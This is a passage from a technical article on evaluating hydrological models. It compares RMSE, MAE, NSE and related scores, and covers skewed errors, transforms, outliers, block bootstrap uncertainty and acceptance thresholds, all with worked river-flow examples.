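In the lognormal example with the mean as the forecast, 91 percent of the errors are smaller than the RMSE, compared with 68 percent for a normal distribution. The band of one RMSE on either side of the forecast runs from −0.51, an impossible flow, to 3.81, so every flow outside it is above the top. A band holding 68 percent of the errors would extend only 1.25 on either side. Two RMSEs hold 96 percent of the errors, close to the normal figure, but 1.8 percent exceed three RMSEs, about seven times the normal share. A user who applied the normal rule would expect too many moderate errors and too few very large ones.

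The ten-day flood shows how far the share of errors smaller than the RMSE can move in either direction. Nine of forecast A's ten errors are smaller than its RMSE, and the error at the peak is three times the RMSE. Only one of forecast B's ten errors is smaller than its RMSE, and the other nine are slightly larger.

Bias mainly shifts the errors larger than the RMSE to one side. If the errors are normal but the forecasts are too high on average by one standard deviation of the errors, 65 percent of the errors are still smaller than the RMSE. Almost all of the larger ones are overforecasts, and a band centred on the forecast is too high.

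### Why river-flow errors break the conditions

River flow cannot fall below zero but can rise to many times its average in a flood, so a model that misses a storm makes a much larger error than any it makes in dry weather. The errors are therefore usually skewed, and their spread grows with the flow. If a rain gauge catches 10 percent too little rain, the simulated flow might be 1 m³/s too low when the river carries 10 m³/s and 50 m³/s too low when it carries 500 m³/s. The flood day then adds as much to the sum of squared errors as 2,500 of the ordinary days. Krause, Boyle and Bäse (2005), in *Comparison of different efficiency criteria for hydrological model assessment*, point out that calibrating on squared errors therefore tends to fit the peaks at the expense of the low flows between storms.

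Errors also persist from one day to the next. A model that misses a storm has too little water in its simulated soil, so its flow stays too low for days, and one that starts the spring with too little snow may be wrong until the melt ends. A year of daily errors therefore contains far fewer than 365 independent errors. Hodson describes both the uneven spread and the dependence between successive errors as typical of rainfall-runoff models.

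Hodson and colleagues measured how poorly a normal distribution fits such errors. They predicted about 14 million daily flows at 1,385 US gauges by rescaling the flow at the nearest other gauge, as in the 2021 study. For each score, they took the error distribution that it suits best, as derived above, and calculated how many bits per observation are needed to encode the errors under that distribution. One bit fewer means that the distribution makes a typical observation twice as probable.

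| Score | Bits per observation |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 11.62 |
| Squared error divided by the variance at each gauge | 11.20 |
| Absolute error | 9.49 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 7.47 |
| Absolute error of square roots | 7.34 |
| Absolute error of logarithms | 7.04 |

The Laplace distribution, which corresponds to absolute error, made a typical observation more than four times as probable as the normal distribution did. Part of the misfit comes from pooling creeks and large rivers under a single σ, but dividing by the variance at each gauge, as NSE does, saved only 0.4 bits. The test used one very simple model, and the errors of a calibrated rainfall-runoff model might be closer to normal. The distribution of errors also does not determine whether a user needs the mean or the median.

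### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

A hydrologist who follows Williams and returns to plain error measures still has to choose one. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, argued that RMSE is an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends not only on the average size of the errors but also on how much their sizes vary and on the square root of their number. They recommended MAE, which depends only on the average size. In one of their examples, sets of four errors all had an MAE of 2, but the RMSE ranged from 2, when all four errors were the same size, to 4, when one was 8 and the others were zero.

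The argument about the number of errors is fairly weak. The largest possible RMSE for a given MAE is √n times the MAE, which grows with n, but the RMSE itself need not. In Chai and Draxler's samples of normal errors, it settled at 1.00 and stayed there up to a million values. RMSE can rise as a record gets longer if the longer record includes more extreme errors. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura make this narrower point in *Eos* (2017), where they also argue that climate models are more accurate than their RMSE values suggest. That conclusion depends on reading RMSE as the average error. For normal errors, the MAE is about 0.8 times the RMSE, so replacing RMSE with MAE lowers every model's reported error by about 20 percent, although the forecasts are the same.

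Chai and Draxler defended RMSE as the better description of normal errors. They also corrected an earlier objection from Willmott's group that measures based on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Distances of 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the rule, but their squares don't, because 16 is more than 4 plus 9. Chai and Draxler showed that the objection applies to MSE but not to RMSE. If two forecasts differ from each other by an RMSE of 2 and one has an RMSE of 3 against the observations, the other's RMSE cannot be more than 5. Chai and Draxler added that the absolute value makes it harder to calculate how a score responds to a model's parameters, which matters when software adjusts them automatically.

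Their claim that model errors are likely to be normal is less well supported. They mention earlier work by Chai in which the RMSE of nitrogen dioxide forecasts was 1.63 to 2.29 times the MAE. The ratio is 1.25 for unbiased normal errors and 1.41 for Laplace errors, and adding a constant bias to normal errors lowers it. The errors in that study therefore had heavy tails or varied in spread.

Hodson considers the choice between RMSE and MAE a false dichotomy, because RMSE is optimal for normal errors, MAE is optimal for Laplace errors, and other scores are better for errors that follow neither. He traces the argument back more than two centuries. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error is theoretically best for normal errors, but let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often works better in practice, because real observations include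 outliers. Hodson also corrects Chai and Draxler's view that MAE suits uniformly distributed errors. They recommend using several measures together, whereas he would weight RMSE and MAE by how well the normal and Laplace distributions fit the errors, and omit one if the evidence clearly favours the other.

The distribution of the errors determines which score describes them best, but a user may still need the mean when the errors are closer to Laplace. In the lognormal example, MAE favours a forecast with 39 percent too little water. Anyone who needs totals, such as a reservoir operator or a hydropower company, should rank forecasts by RMSE and check PBIAS. MAE is a better choice when the harm from an error is proportional to its size.

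Both RMSE and MAE are worth publishing in either case, because the gap between them shows how uneven the errors are. Squared error has traditionally had the advantage that it can be split into systematic and unsystematic parts. That advantage has narrowed, since Robeson and Willmott's *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* shows how to split MAE as well.

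### Logarithms and square roots

Modellers often take the logarithm or the square root of both series before calculating NSE or RMSE. If errors are proportional to flow, their spread after taking logarithms is the same at all flows, because an error of 10 percent changes the logarithm by the same amount at any flow. Square roots even out the spread if it grows with the square root of the flow. In the rain gauge example, the squared error on the flood day is 2,500 times that on the ordinary day, compared with 50 times after taking square roots and an equal error after taking logarithms.

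This can change which forecast wins. Forecast A, which missed the peak of the ten-day flood, does better than B on the transformed flows.

| Forecast | NSE | NSE of square roots | NSE of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.944 |
| B | 0.916 | 0.865 | 0.777 |

Krause and colleagues found an even sharper conflict in six months of daily flow from the Wilde Gera, a small German catchment. They made 10,000 artificial simulations by multiplying each day's flow by a random factor between 0.1 and 3. The simulation with the highest NSE of log flows, 0.28, had an ordinary NSE of −0.17, although other simulations reached an ordinary NSE of 0.44.

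Taking logarithms does not make NSE much better at detecting a constant percentage error. When Krause and colleagues multiplied every flow by 0.7, NSE was 0.85 for the flows and 0.81 for their logarithms. Both scores look good, although the simulation is 30 percent too low every day.

A transform also changes the best forecast. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that if a modeller applies any reversible function g to both series and then uses squared error, the best forecast is the mean of g(Y), converted back with the inverse of g. For logarithms this is the geometric mean, which equals the median if the flow is lognormal. The table applies this rule to the lognormal example.

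| Score to minimise | Best forecast | PBIAS of that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.65 | 0% |
| Squared error of square roots | 1.28 | −22% |
| Squared error of logarithms | 1.00 | −39% |
| Absolute error, with or without a transform | 1.00 | −39% |

The last row covers all three versions because taking logarithms or square roots doesn't change the order of the flows, so the same flow is the median in each.

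A model fitted to logarithms or square roots therefore forecasts too little water on average unless the modeller corrects it. For square roots, the modeller squares the forecast and adds the variance of the errors in the square roots. In the example, 1.28 plus 0.36 gives 1.65. For logarithms, Hodson and colleagues multiply the forecast by exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the errors in the logarithms. This factor is 1.05 when σ is 0.3 and 1.65 when σ is 1.

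They argue that fitting on a well-chosen scale and then correcting the result estimates the mean more accurately than fitting to MSE directly. This is right if the logarithms are normal. In a long record, the corrected estimate of the mean then has a variance about 13 percent lower than that of the plain average when σ is 1, and about 44 percent lower when σ is 1.5.

If the logarithms are not normal, exp(σ²/2) is the wrong factor, and a longer record does not correct it. For Laplace errors with a σ of 1, the right factor is 2, so using exp(σ²/2), which is 1.65, would leave the forecast 18 percent too low. This matters because absolute error, which suits Laplace errors, fitted the logarithms better than squared error in their test on 1,385 gauges. A safer factor is the average ratio of observed to forecast flow over the calibration period, which assumes only that the ratio behaves the same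 way at all flows.

Some modellers calibrate to the average of the ordinary NSE and the NSE of the logarithms of flow, to balance floods and low flows. Hodson and colleagues note that the resulting forecast lies between the mean and the median and has no simple correction.

Zero has no logarithm, so logarithms fail on rivers that dry up, though square roots still work. Replacing zeros with a small constant makes the score depend on that constant. If the model forecasts 1 m³/s on a dry day, the squared error of the logarithms is 48 with a constant of 0.001 m³/s and 21 with 0.01 m³/s. Hodson considers this workaround acceptable when zeros are rare. For rivers with many dry days, he describes a combined likelihood in which one part gives the chance of zero flow and the other treats the remaining flows as lognormal.

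No transform of this kind removes the correlation between successive errors.

### Checking the errors

A modeller can find out which of these problems a forecast has with a spreadsheet, preferably using the test period.

1. Plot the errors against the forecast flow, not the observed flow, and compare their standard deviations for low, middle and high forecasts. A fan shape means that the spread grows with the flow.
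2. Calculate PBIAS and the share of days on which the forecast was too high. For skewed flows, a PBIAS near zero with a share well above half points to a forecast of the mean. A clearly negative PBIAS with a share near half points to the median.
3. Divide MAE by RMSE. The result is about 0.80 for unbiased normal errors and 0.71 for Laplace errors. In the lognormal example it is 0.58 for the mean forecast.
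4. Count the share of errors smaller than the RMSE. If it is far from 68 percent, don't present the RMSE as a margin of error.
5. Calculate the correlation between each error and the one before it. A value near zero supports treating the errors as independent.
6. If the spread grows with the flow, repeat the first check on square roots and logarithms and keep the scale with the most even spread. After fitting on that scale, convert the forecasts back to the original units, correct them if the user needs the mean, and recalculate PBIAS.

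If the errors fail the third or fourth check, the modeller can still state a margin without assuming any distribution, by sorting the errors within each range of forecast flow and reporting their 16th and 84th percentiles. The middle 68 percent of the errors lie between these limits, which need not be the same distance from zero.

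## Outliers, heavy tails and how uncertain a score is

A few very large errors can determine the score for a whole record. An outlier, a value far from the rest of the data, may be a recording mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, or a real extreme, such as a flood. Squaring gives it so much weight that it can make a good forecast score badly or a poor one score well.

In the table, only day 5 of the ten-day flood changes, and forecast A's other nine days stay the same. Flows, RMSE and MAE are in m³/s.

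| Day 5 | Observed | Forecast | NSE | RMSE | MAE | PBIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 40 | 30 | 0.885 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −3.9% |
| Observation mistyped | 400 | 30 | −0.03 | 117 | 37.7 | −68% |
| Real flood | 400 | 300 | 0.925 | 31.6 | 10.7 | −18% |
| Forecast mistyped | 40 | 300 | −68.8 | 82.2 | 26.7 | +146% |

If someone types 400 instead of 40 for the observed peak, forecast A appears slightly worse than forecasting the observed mean. If the river really reached 400 m³/s and the forecast was 300, the error at the peak is ten times the original error, yet NSE rises because the sum of squared errors grows 90-fold while the sum of squared distances of the observations from their mean grows 138-fold.

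A single wrong observation can lower NSE only to a limit, because it increases both the sum of squared errors and the sum of squared deviations from the observed mean. As the mistake grows, NSE approaches −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten days and −0.003 for a year of daily values, however good the other forecasts are. An NSE near zero for a model that normally does well, together with a very large PBIAS, is a reason to look for a bad gauge reading. A wrong forecast value can lower NSE without limit, because it doesn't change the variance of the observations.

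### How few days can decide a score

Floods are more common than mistakes in real records and have a similar effect. Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, cite two earlier measurements. In one river basin, 10 of about 4,000 time steps contributed about 70 percent of a model's total error. In many of 671 US basins, fewer than 20 days in a 15-year test period contributed half of the total error. If the errors were normal with a constant spread, the largest 0.5 percent would contribute only about 5 percent of the sum of squared errors.

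Skewed flow alone can produce figures like these. Suppose flow is lognormal and a model is wrong by the same percentage every day. If the logarithm of flow has a standard deviation of 1, the 0.5 percent of days with the highest flow contribute 28 percent of the squared error. With a standard deviation of 1.3, they contribute just over half.

Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, traced the instability of NSE to these heavy tails, meaning that very large squared errors are far more frequent than normal errors would produce. They measured the score's sampling uncertainty, which is how much it would change if the record contained a different selection of years. In more than half of the 671 US catchments they studied, the interval that held 90 percent of the resulting scores was wider than 0.1, and many published comparisons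 rank models on smaller differences than that.

Lamontagne, Barber and Vogel (2020), in *Improved Estimators of Model Performance Efficiency for Skewed Hydrologic Data*, treated NSE as an estimate of the efficiency a model would reach on an infinitely long record. In computer experiments based on 447 catchments, NSE was nearly right on average but varied enormously from one artificial record to the next. The NSE of the logarithms of flow was stable but overestimated the efficiency for the untransformed flows.

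A simple case shows why it is too high. Let observed and simulated flow both be lognormal, with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ of the logarithms, and let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms. The NSE of the logarithms is then 2ρ − 1, and the efficiency for the flows themselves is:

Efficiency = 1 − 2(exp(2σ²) − exp(σ²(1 + ρ))) / (exp(2σ²) − exp(σ²))

With ρ = 0.95, the NSE of the logarithms is 0.90 for any σ. The NSE of the flows is 0.85 when σ is 1 and 0.76 when σ is 1.5.

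Lamontagne and colleagues proposed estimators of the efficiency based on a mixture of lognormal distributions. The modeller fits the distributions to all the days and calculates the efficiency from the fitted parameters, so a few floods have less influence on the result. Unlike ordinary NSE, this method assumes a shape for the distribution. If the largest floods depart from the lognormal shape, the estimate will be wrong even though it is stable.

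McCuen and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of the Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiency Index*, derived an approximate sampling distribution for NSE, which gives confidence intervals and significance tests. Using real and hypothetical data, they found that outliers could change NSE significantly, and so could a bias or a shift in time, as with the misdated ten-day flood. The time step of the data had little effect unless the sample was small. This would be expected if the number of separate events limits the information in a record, because taking more frequent readings of one flood doesn't add another event.

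### Mistake or event

A modeller should first find the days that contribute most to the score by sorting the squared errors from largest to smallest, dividing each by their sum, and counting how many days it takes to reach half the total. For forecast A, one day is enough, since it accounts for 90 percent of the sum. Forecast B needs five of the ten days. If a dozen days out of 5,000 make up half the sum in a real record, the modeller should look at each of them.

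The size of an error cannot show whether the observation is wrong, but other evidence often can:

- Check the rainfall. A tenfold rise in flow without heavy rain, snowmelt or a dam release upstream is suspicious.
- Compare gauges upstream and downstream. A real flood normally passes them too.
- Look at the shape. Rivers usually fall more slowly than they rise, so a single high day between two ordinary ones suggests a typing error on all but very small or flashy streams.
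- Try simple factors. A value that fits its neighbours after division by 10 or by 35.3 probably has a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit.
- Find out how the gauge measured the flow. Most gauges record water level, and hydrologists convert it to flow with a curve fitted to past measurements. Few of those measurements date from large floods, so a real flood may have an observed value that is far off.

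If an outlier is a proven measurement error, the modeller should correct it or drop that day for every model in the comparison. A real flood stays in the record. The decision has to rest on evidence about the measurement, not the size of the forecast error, because deleting any model's worst days improves its score. If the evidence is unclear, the modeller can publish the score with and without that day.

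Legates and McCabe (1999), in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, suggested using the gap between RMSE and MAE as a quicker warning sign. For three ways of estimating monthly evaporation in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, from 1981 to 1983, RMSE was 1.2 to 1.3 times MAE, about the ratio for normal errors. For monthly runoff in the East River basin in Colorado from 1972 to 1989, RMSE was 19 mm and MAE 11 mm, a ratio of 1.7. The runoff errors were much more uneven, so a few months accounted for most of the score. The gap doesn't show whether large errors come from mistakes or real events, so a modeller still has to check the individual days.

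### Resampling whole years

Once the record is clean, the modeller can estimate how much the score depends on the particular years in it. This is usually done with the bootstrap, which builds artificial records by drawing pieces of the real one at random. Legates and McCabe recommended the bootstrap for NSE because there was no simple formula for the significance of an NSE score. In their version, the modeller draws individual pairs of observed and simulated values.

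Resampling individual days of a daily flow record gives intervals that are much too narrow. Suppose one ten-day flood in a ten-year record contributes half the squared error. A resample of 3,650 single days contains on average ten flood days, give or take about three, so nearly every resample contains a similar amount of flood, and the chance of drawing no flood days is about 1 in 22,000. But the flood was a single event, and another decade might have had none or two. If the modeller resamples whole years instead, the flood is missing from 35 percent of the resamples.

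The same problem arises without a flood. If the errors are normal and each is 0.9 times the previous one plus an independent random term, a year of daily errors carries as much information about the MSE as about 38 independent errors. Resampling single days would treat them as 365 independent errors, making the interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Clark and Shook, in *Using gumboot*, explain why their R package, gumboot, draws blocks of one year. A year keeps the day-to-day dependence and the seasonal cycle intact, while shorter blocks would mix seasons. The procedure has four steps:

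1. Divide the record into years. The package starts them in October by default.
2. Draw as many years as the record holds, at random and with replacement, so that some years appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each day's forecast with its observation.
3. Calculate NSE for the drawn years together, with a new observed mean.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, sort the values and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

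The result is called a tolerance interval in the package because it describes how the score varies between samples, rather than giving a confidence interval around a true value.

A hypothetical ten-year record has nine ordinary years and one year with a large flood. The mean observed flow is the same every year, so the yearly sums of squares can be added to get the totals for the whole record. In each ordinary year, the squared errors add up to 20 and the squared distances of the observations from their mean add up to 100, so the NSE is 0.80. In the flood year, the sums are 800 and 1,000, so the NSE is 0.20. The NSE for the whole record is 1 − 980/1,900 = 0.48.

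| Times the flood year is drawn | Chance | NSE of the resample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.31 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0.28 or lower |

The 90 percent interval runs from 0.31 to 0.80. Readers of a paper that reported only 0.48 would not know that the model might score 0.80 in the next quiet decade.

The jackknife is a simpler check that leaves out one year at a time and recalculates the score. If m is the number of years, NSEᵢ the score without year i and NSEₘ the mean of these m scores, the standard error is:

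Standard error = √((m − 1)/m × Σ(NSEᵢ − NSEₘ)²)

In the example, the score is 0.47 with an ordinary year left out and 0.80 with the flood year left out. The jackknife standard error is 0.30, while the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores is 0.18. The two estimates differ because one year dominates, so a large gap between them is a warning. The jackknife also shows which year is responsible.

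gumboot reports both standard errors and a third figure, the jackknife-after-bootstrap, which measures how much the bootstrap results depend on individual years. According to the package manual, *Bootstrap Analyses of Sampling Uncertainty in Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* (Clark and Shook, 2025), it requires at least ten years by default, each with at least 100 days of flow above zero. This rules out many short records and some rivers that dry up.

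Resampling cannot add a flood that the record lacks. A ten-year record has only an 18 percent chance of containing a flood of the size that occurs on average once in 50 years. Without its flood year, the example would have only nine ordinary years, all alike, so every resample would score 0.80 and the interval would have no width. Droughts and wet spells that last several years also make the intervals too narrow, because neighbouring years are then not independent. A wide interval is therefore better evidence that a score is uncertain than a narrow one is that it is precise.

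### Comparing two models on the same years

Two models' scores can have wide, overlapping intervals even when one model is clearly better. Both models are scored on the same floods and quiet years, so their scores rise and fall together, and the difference between them may vary much less than either score. The modeller should therefore draw a set of years, score both models on it, record the difference, and repeat.

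Model P is the one in the example. Model Q has 10 percent less squared error than P in every year. Model R's squared errors in the ordinary years sum to 15, compared with 20 for P, but its squared error in the flood year is 900, compared with 800 for P.

| Times the flood year is drawn | NSE of P | NSE of Q | NSE of R | Q minus P | R minus P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
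| 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Q beats P in every resample, and the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from +0.02 to +0.07, even though their separate intervals, 0.38 to 0.82 for Q and 0.31 to 0.80 for P, overlap almost completely. The interval for R minus P runs from −0.07 to +0.05, and the sign of the difference depends on whether the resample contains the flood year, so only a longer record can settle whether R is better than P.

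In the largest application of resampling to model choice, Knoben and colleagues took 36 rainfall-runoff models that they had calibrated in earlier work on 559 US basins, using KGE instead of NSE. For each basin they found the model with the highest test score and resampled the years 1,000 times to get a 90 percent interval for that score. They counted every model whose score fell inside the interval as equivalent to the best, instead of using paired differences.

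The number of equivalent models depended strongly on the river. The Satsop River in Washington State, whose flow is strongly seasonal and regular, had the narrowest interval, and only a handful of models fell inside it. All 36 models fell inside the interval in seven basins, including Millers Creek in Texas, where irregular storms produce the flow and the interval was the widest. One model was equivalent to the best in 362 basins, although it had the top score in only slightly more than 70. Four models were enough to cover 95 percent of the basins and ten to cover them all, while choosing by the top score alone would have selected almost every model in at least one basin. With a version of KGE that emphasises low flows, it took eight models to cover 95 percent of the basins and 19 to cover them all.

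The study shows convincingly that a top score is a weak reason to choose a model. But it probably overstates how many models are indistinguishable, because the test ignores the pairing. Its rule would count P as equivalent to Q, even though Q is better every year. Knoben and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate intervals for the other models, and suggest measuring how far the models' intervals overlap. That would not solve the pairing problem, because the intervals of P and Q overlap almost completely.

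### Scores that react less to outliers

A modeller can also use a different score. The table shows how forecast A's NSE and three alternative scores, explained below, respond to the mistyped observation and to the real flood of 400 m³/s.

| Score | Original values | Observation mistyped | Real flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.885 | −0.03 | 0.925 |
| Absolute-value NSE | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Bounded NSE | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.86 |
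| K-explained variation, order 2 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Using MAE instead of RMSE reduces the influence of an outlier but does not remove it. The mistyped observation multiplies forecast A's RMSE by 35 and its MAE by 22. Onyutha (2024) warns in *Pros and cons of various efficiency criteria for hydrological model performance evaluation* that a single outlier can dominate MAE too.

Onyutha tested several scores on an artificial series with a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. He compared the series with an identical copy, then replaced values one at a time with outliers at least three times the 75th percentile, until about 5 percent of the values were outliers. RMSE and MAE rose with each one. He also writes that NSE became less negative, which would be an improvement, but NSE should get worse. With 100 values and outliers of 2.0 in place of average values, it falls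 from 1 to 0.73 after one outlier and to 0.34 after five. Between one outlier and five, RMSE rises from 0.15 to 0.34 and MAE from 0.015 to 0.075, so MAE grows by a larger factor. Since the copy was otherwise perfect, the outliers caused all of the error, and the experiment cannot show how much they would matter among the ordinary errors of a real forecast.

Legates and McCabe recommended applying the same idea to NSE by replacing the squares with absolute values:

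Absolute-value NSE = 1 − Σ|f − o| / Σ|o − ō|

In Legates and McCabe's evaporation example, the three methods had NSE values of −0.30, 0.48 and 0.85, and absolute-value scores of −0.14, 0.32 and 0.64. The order is the same, but the scale differs. When errors and observations have distributions of similar shape, the ratio of absolute values is roughly the square root of the ratio of squares, so an NSE of 0.75 corresponds to an absolute-value score of about 0.5. Legates and McCabe saw the lower values as an advantage because they thought NSE made mediocre models look good. But readers who apply NSE thresholds to the absolute-value score will reject good models.

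The absolute-value form also rewards forecasts that are too low, because forecasting the observed mean still scores zero, while the median is the constant forecast with the smallest absolute error. Forecasting the median of 14 m³/s on every day of the ten-day flood scores 0.10. In the lognormal example, the median forecast scores 0.11 even though it predicts 39 percent too little water.

Legates and McCabe preferred a version of the absolute-value efficiency that replaces the observed mean with a seasonal average. On the East River, this lowered the model's score from 0.66 to 0.06, a much larger drop than the one from 0.82 to 0.66 caused by switching from squares to absolute values.

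**The bounded NSE.** Mathevet, Michel and colleagues (2006), in *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion for better model assessment*, wanted to average NSE over many rivers, where one catastrophic failure can dominate the mean. They rescaled it so that it runs from −1 to 1:

Bounded NSE = NSE / (2 − NSE)

Converting NSE to NSE/(2 − NSE) leaves scores of 0 and 1 the same, but changes an NSE of −68.8 to −0.97. In a test of three hourly rainfall-runoff models on 313 basins, most of them in France and the United States, the worst NSE of one model was −17.8, which alone lowers an average over 313 basins by almost 0.06. The models' mean NSE values were 0.557, 0.529 and 0.385, with standard deviations between 0.60 and 1.21. On the bounded scale, the means were 0.489, 0.455 and 0.387, and the standard deviations were about 0.3.

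The researchers then drew 500 random groups of 5, 10 and 50 basins. With ordinary NSE, the weakest of the three models scored higher than the strongest in some groups, even some with 50 basins. On the bounded scale, 50 basins seemed enough to separate those two models, but were not enough to separate the two best, whose scores differed by only 0.03.

The bounded version does not reduce the effect of outliers within a single record. It is calculated from NSE alone, so it ranks models on one river exactly as NSE does, and a mistyped observed peak lowers both scores. For summarising many rivers, the median of ordinary NSE is simpler, and readers already understand its scale. As Mathevet and colleagues objected, the ranking can depend on which percentile the modeller picks. Their mean of bounded scores hides this dependence, but a modeller can show it by publishing several percentiles.

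**Knowable moments.** Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, still considers NSE the best metric for judging a model, but argues that one score is not enough when the data are far from normal. He measures spread without squaring. Take p values at random and find the expected gap between the largest and the smallest. The K-explained variation of order p is:

K-explained variation = 1 − expected gap between p errors / expected gap between p observations

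For p = 2, this compares the average difference between two days' errors with the average difference between two days' flows. In the ten-day flood these are 3.0 and 11.1 m³/s, so forecast A scores 0.73. A larger p gives more weight to the extremes. At p = 10, each difference is the range over all ten days, and forecast A scores 0.60. Koutsoyiannis calls these quantities knowable moments because a sample can give reliable estimates of them at high orders, which it can't do for averages of third, fourth or higher powers.

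The user can partly control the emphasis on extremes by choosing the order, but even at order 2 the mistyped observation lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.10. The measure also does not account for bias, for which Koutsoyiannis defines a separate index. Few people have used the measure, so a reader has little to compare a score with.

Koutsoyiannis tested both measures on 1,000 artificial lognormal values, using a smoothed version that missed the peaks as the simulated series. Switching measures made little difference, with an NSE of 0.02 and a K-explained variation of 0.04. Transforming both series had a much larger effect. He used λ ln(1 + x/λ), which leaves values far below λ almost unchanged, behaves like a logarithm far above it and works for zeros. NSE rose to 0.48 and K-explained variation to 0.29. Ordinary logarithms gave an NSE of 0.28, but only after he removed the 24 percent of points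 where either value was zero.

He argues that a model which does well after such a transformation isn't useless, even if it fails on the original scale. That is reasonable for someone studying the process, but less so for a flood forecaster. He also chose λ to maximise a score, which accounts for part of the improvement. A modeller who uses the method should set λ on the calibration period and keep it for the test period.

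The Model Fidelity Metric, which Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric (MFM)*, departs furthest from squared error. Like KGE, it combines three components by distance from an ideal point. Accuracy is a normalised absolute error with an extra penalty for wrong timing. Variability compares the Shannon entropy of the two series, a measure of how widely their values spread over the possible range. Distribution similarity is the overlap between their histograms. They tested the metric on artificial series and on the catchments that Clark and colleagues had used. They report that it stayed stable where flow barely varies and was less prone than KGE to give misleading scores when errors cancel.

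The histogram part resists outliers if the bins are fixed, because one wrong value among 3,650 can change the overlap by at most 1/3,650. But if software sets the bins from the range of the data, a reading of 400 in a record that otherwise stops at 40 can push all the other days into one or two bins, and the overlap will look nearly perfect. The score also requires choices that NSE does not, including the bins and the strength of the timing penalty. Combining the three parts is another subjective choice, so Hodson's objection to composite scores applies too. For now the parts are more useful than the total, because each describes a recognisable fault.

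### When the floods are what matters

Reducing the weight of large errors has a serious drawback, because on many rivers the large errors happen on the days that matter most. An error of 1 or 2 m³/s in a dry week doesn't matter to a flood-warning service. Wu and colleagues accept that NSE's sensitivity to outliers makes it well suited to judging peak flow.

Suppose the river in the ten-day flood actually reached 400 m³/s on day 5. Forecast X is exactly right on the other nine days but predicts only 40 m³/s for day 5. Forecast Y predicts 300 m³/s for day 5 and is 30 m³/s too high on every other day.

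| Forecast | MAE | Absolute-value NSE | NSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 114 |
| Y | 37 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 43 |

MAE and the absolute-value NSE slightly favour X, which would have given no warning of the flood. A score based on the median error would rate X as perfect. NSE and RMSE strongly favour Y, which is the more useful forecast for people living beside the river. Scores that give little weight to the flood are therefore unsuitable for judging flood warnings.

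The objection justifies giving floods a large weight, but it doesn't make the score more certain. A score that depends mainly on floods has only as many useful data points as there are floods, which may be three or four in ten years. Having so few makes the interval more important, and the paired comparison shows whether the better model did better on several floods or only one.

NSE is also an imperfect calibration target for floods. In *On the choice of calibration metrics for high flow estimation*, Mizukami and colleagues (2019) calibrated two hydrological models on 492 US basins with different scores. Calibrating on the bias in annual peaks gave the best estimates of annual peak flow. The estimates from NSE were more than 20 percent worse, mainly because NSE favours simulations that vary too little, and those from KGE were better than those from NSE. But the peak-bias score did poorly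 on other measures of high flow, so it is too narrow to use alone.

A flood forecaster can keep NSE or RMSE for the whole record and add a table of the largest floods, giving the observed peak, forecast peak and timing error for each. These floods are few enough to list individually, and the table shows what an average would hide, including whether one flood largely determined the score. Someone who manages water supply through dry summers should give more weight to MAE or a score on transformed flows, and check PBIAS.

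## Acceptance thresholds and comparisons between rivers and models

Many hydrologists use the 2007 guidelines by Moriasi and colleagues to judge whether a score is good enough. The guidelines sort values of NSE, RSR and PBIAS into four ratings. The PBIAS limits apply to both overestimates and underestimates.

| Rating | NSE | RSR | PBIAS, river flow | PBIAS, sediment | PBIAS, nitrogen and phosphorus |
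|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | above 0.75 | below 0.50 | below 10% | below 15% | below 25% |
| Good | 0.65–0.75 | 0.50–0.60 | 10–15% | 15–30% | 25–40% |
| Satisfactory | 0.50–0.65 | 0.60–0.70 | 15–25% | 30–55% | 40–70% |
| Unsatisfactory | below 0.50 | above 0.70 | above 25% | above 55% | above 70% |

A satisfactory simulation of river flow needs an NSE above 0.50, an RSR below 0.70 and a PBIAS within ±25 percent. The PBIAS limit is ±55 percent for sediment and ±70 percent for nitrogen and phosphorus.

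The ratings are meant for monthly values from long simulations. Moriasi and colleagues ask modellers to compare graphs of simulated and observed flow before calculating any score. They also want stricter limits in the calibration period than in the test period, because the modeller has tuned the parameters to the calibration data. Their chart for calibrating by hand requires an NSE above 0.65 and a mean flow within 10 percent of the observed mean.

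### Where the limits came from

Moriasi and colleagues surveyed the limits that earlier modellers had set for their own projects, and these varied widely. One study from 1999 called an NSE above 0.36 satisfactory, one from 1997 required 0.40 and one from 2001 required 0.50, while others required 0.65 or 0.80. The limit of 0.50 lies in the middle of this range.

RSR was a new score with no earlier limits, so the researchers took 0.50, from the guideline by Singh and colleagues, as the limit for "very good". They write that the next two limits are 10 and 20 percent greater, which would give 0.55 and 0.60. But their table has 0.60 and 0.70, so they evidently added 10 and 20 percent of the standard deviation instead.

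The limits of 10, 15 and 25 percent for bias in river flow match those Donigian and colleagues used in 1983 for the catchment model HSPF. The 2007 guidelines set wider limits for sediment and nutrients because those measurements are less accurate.

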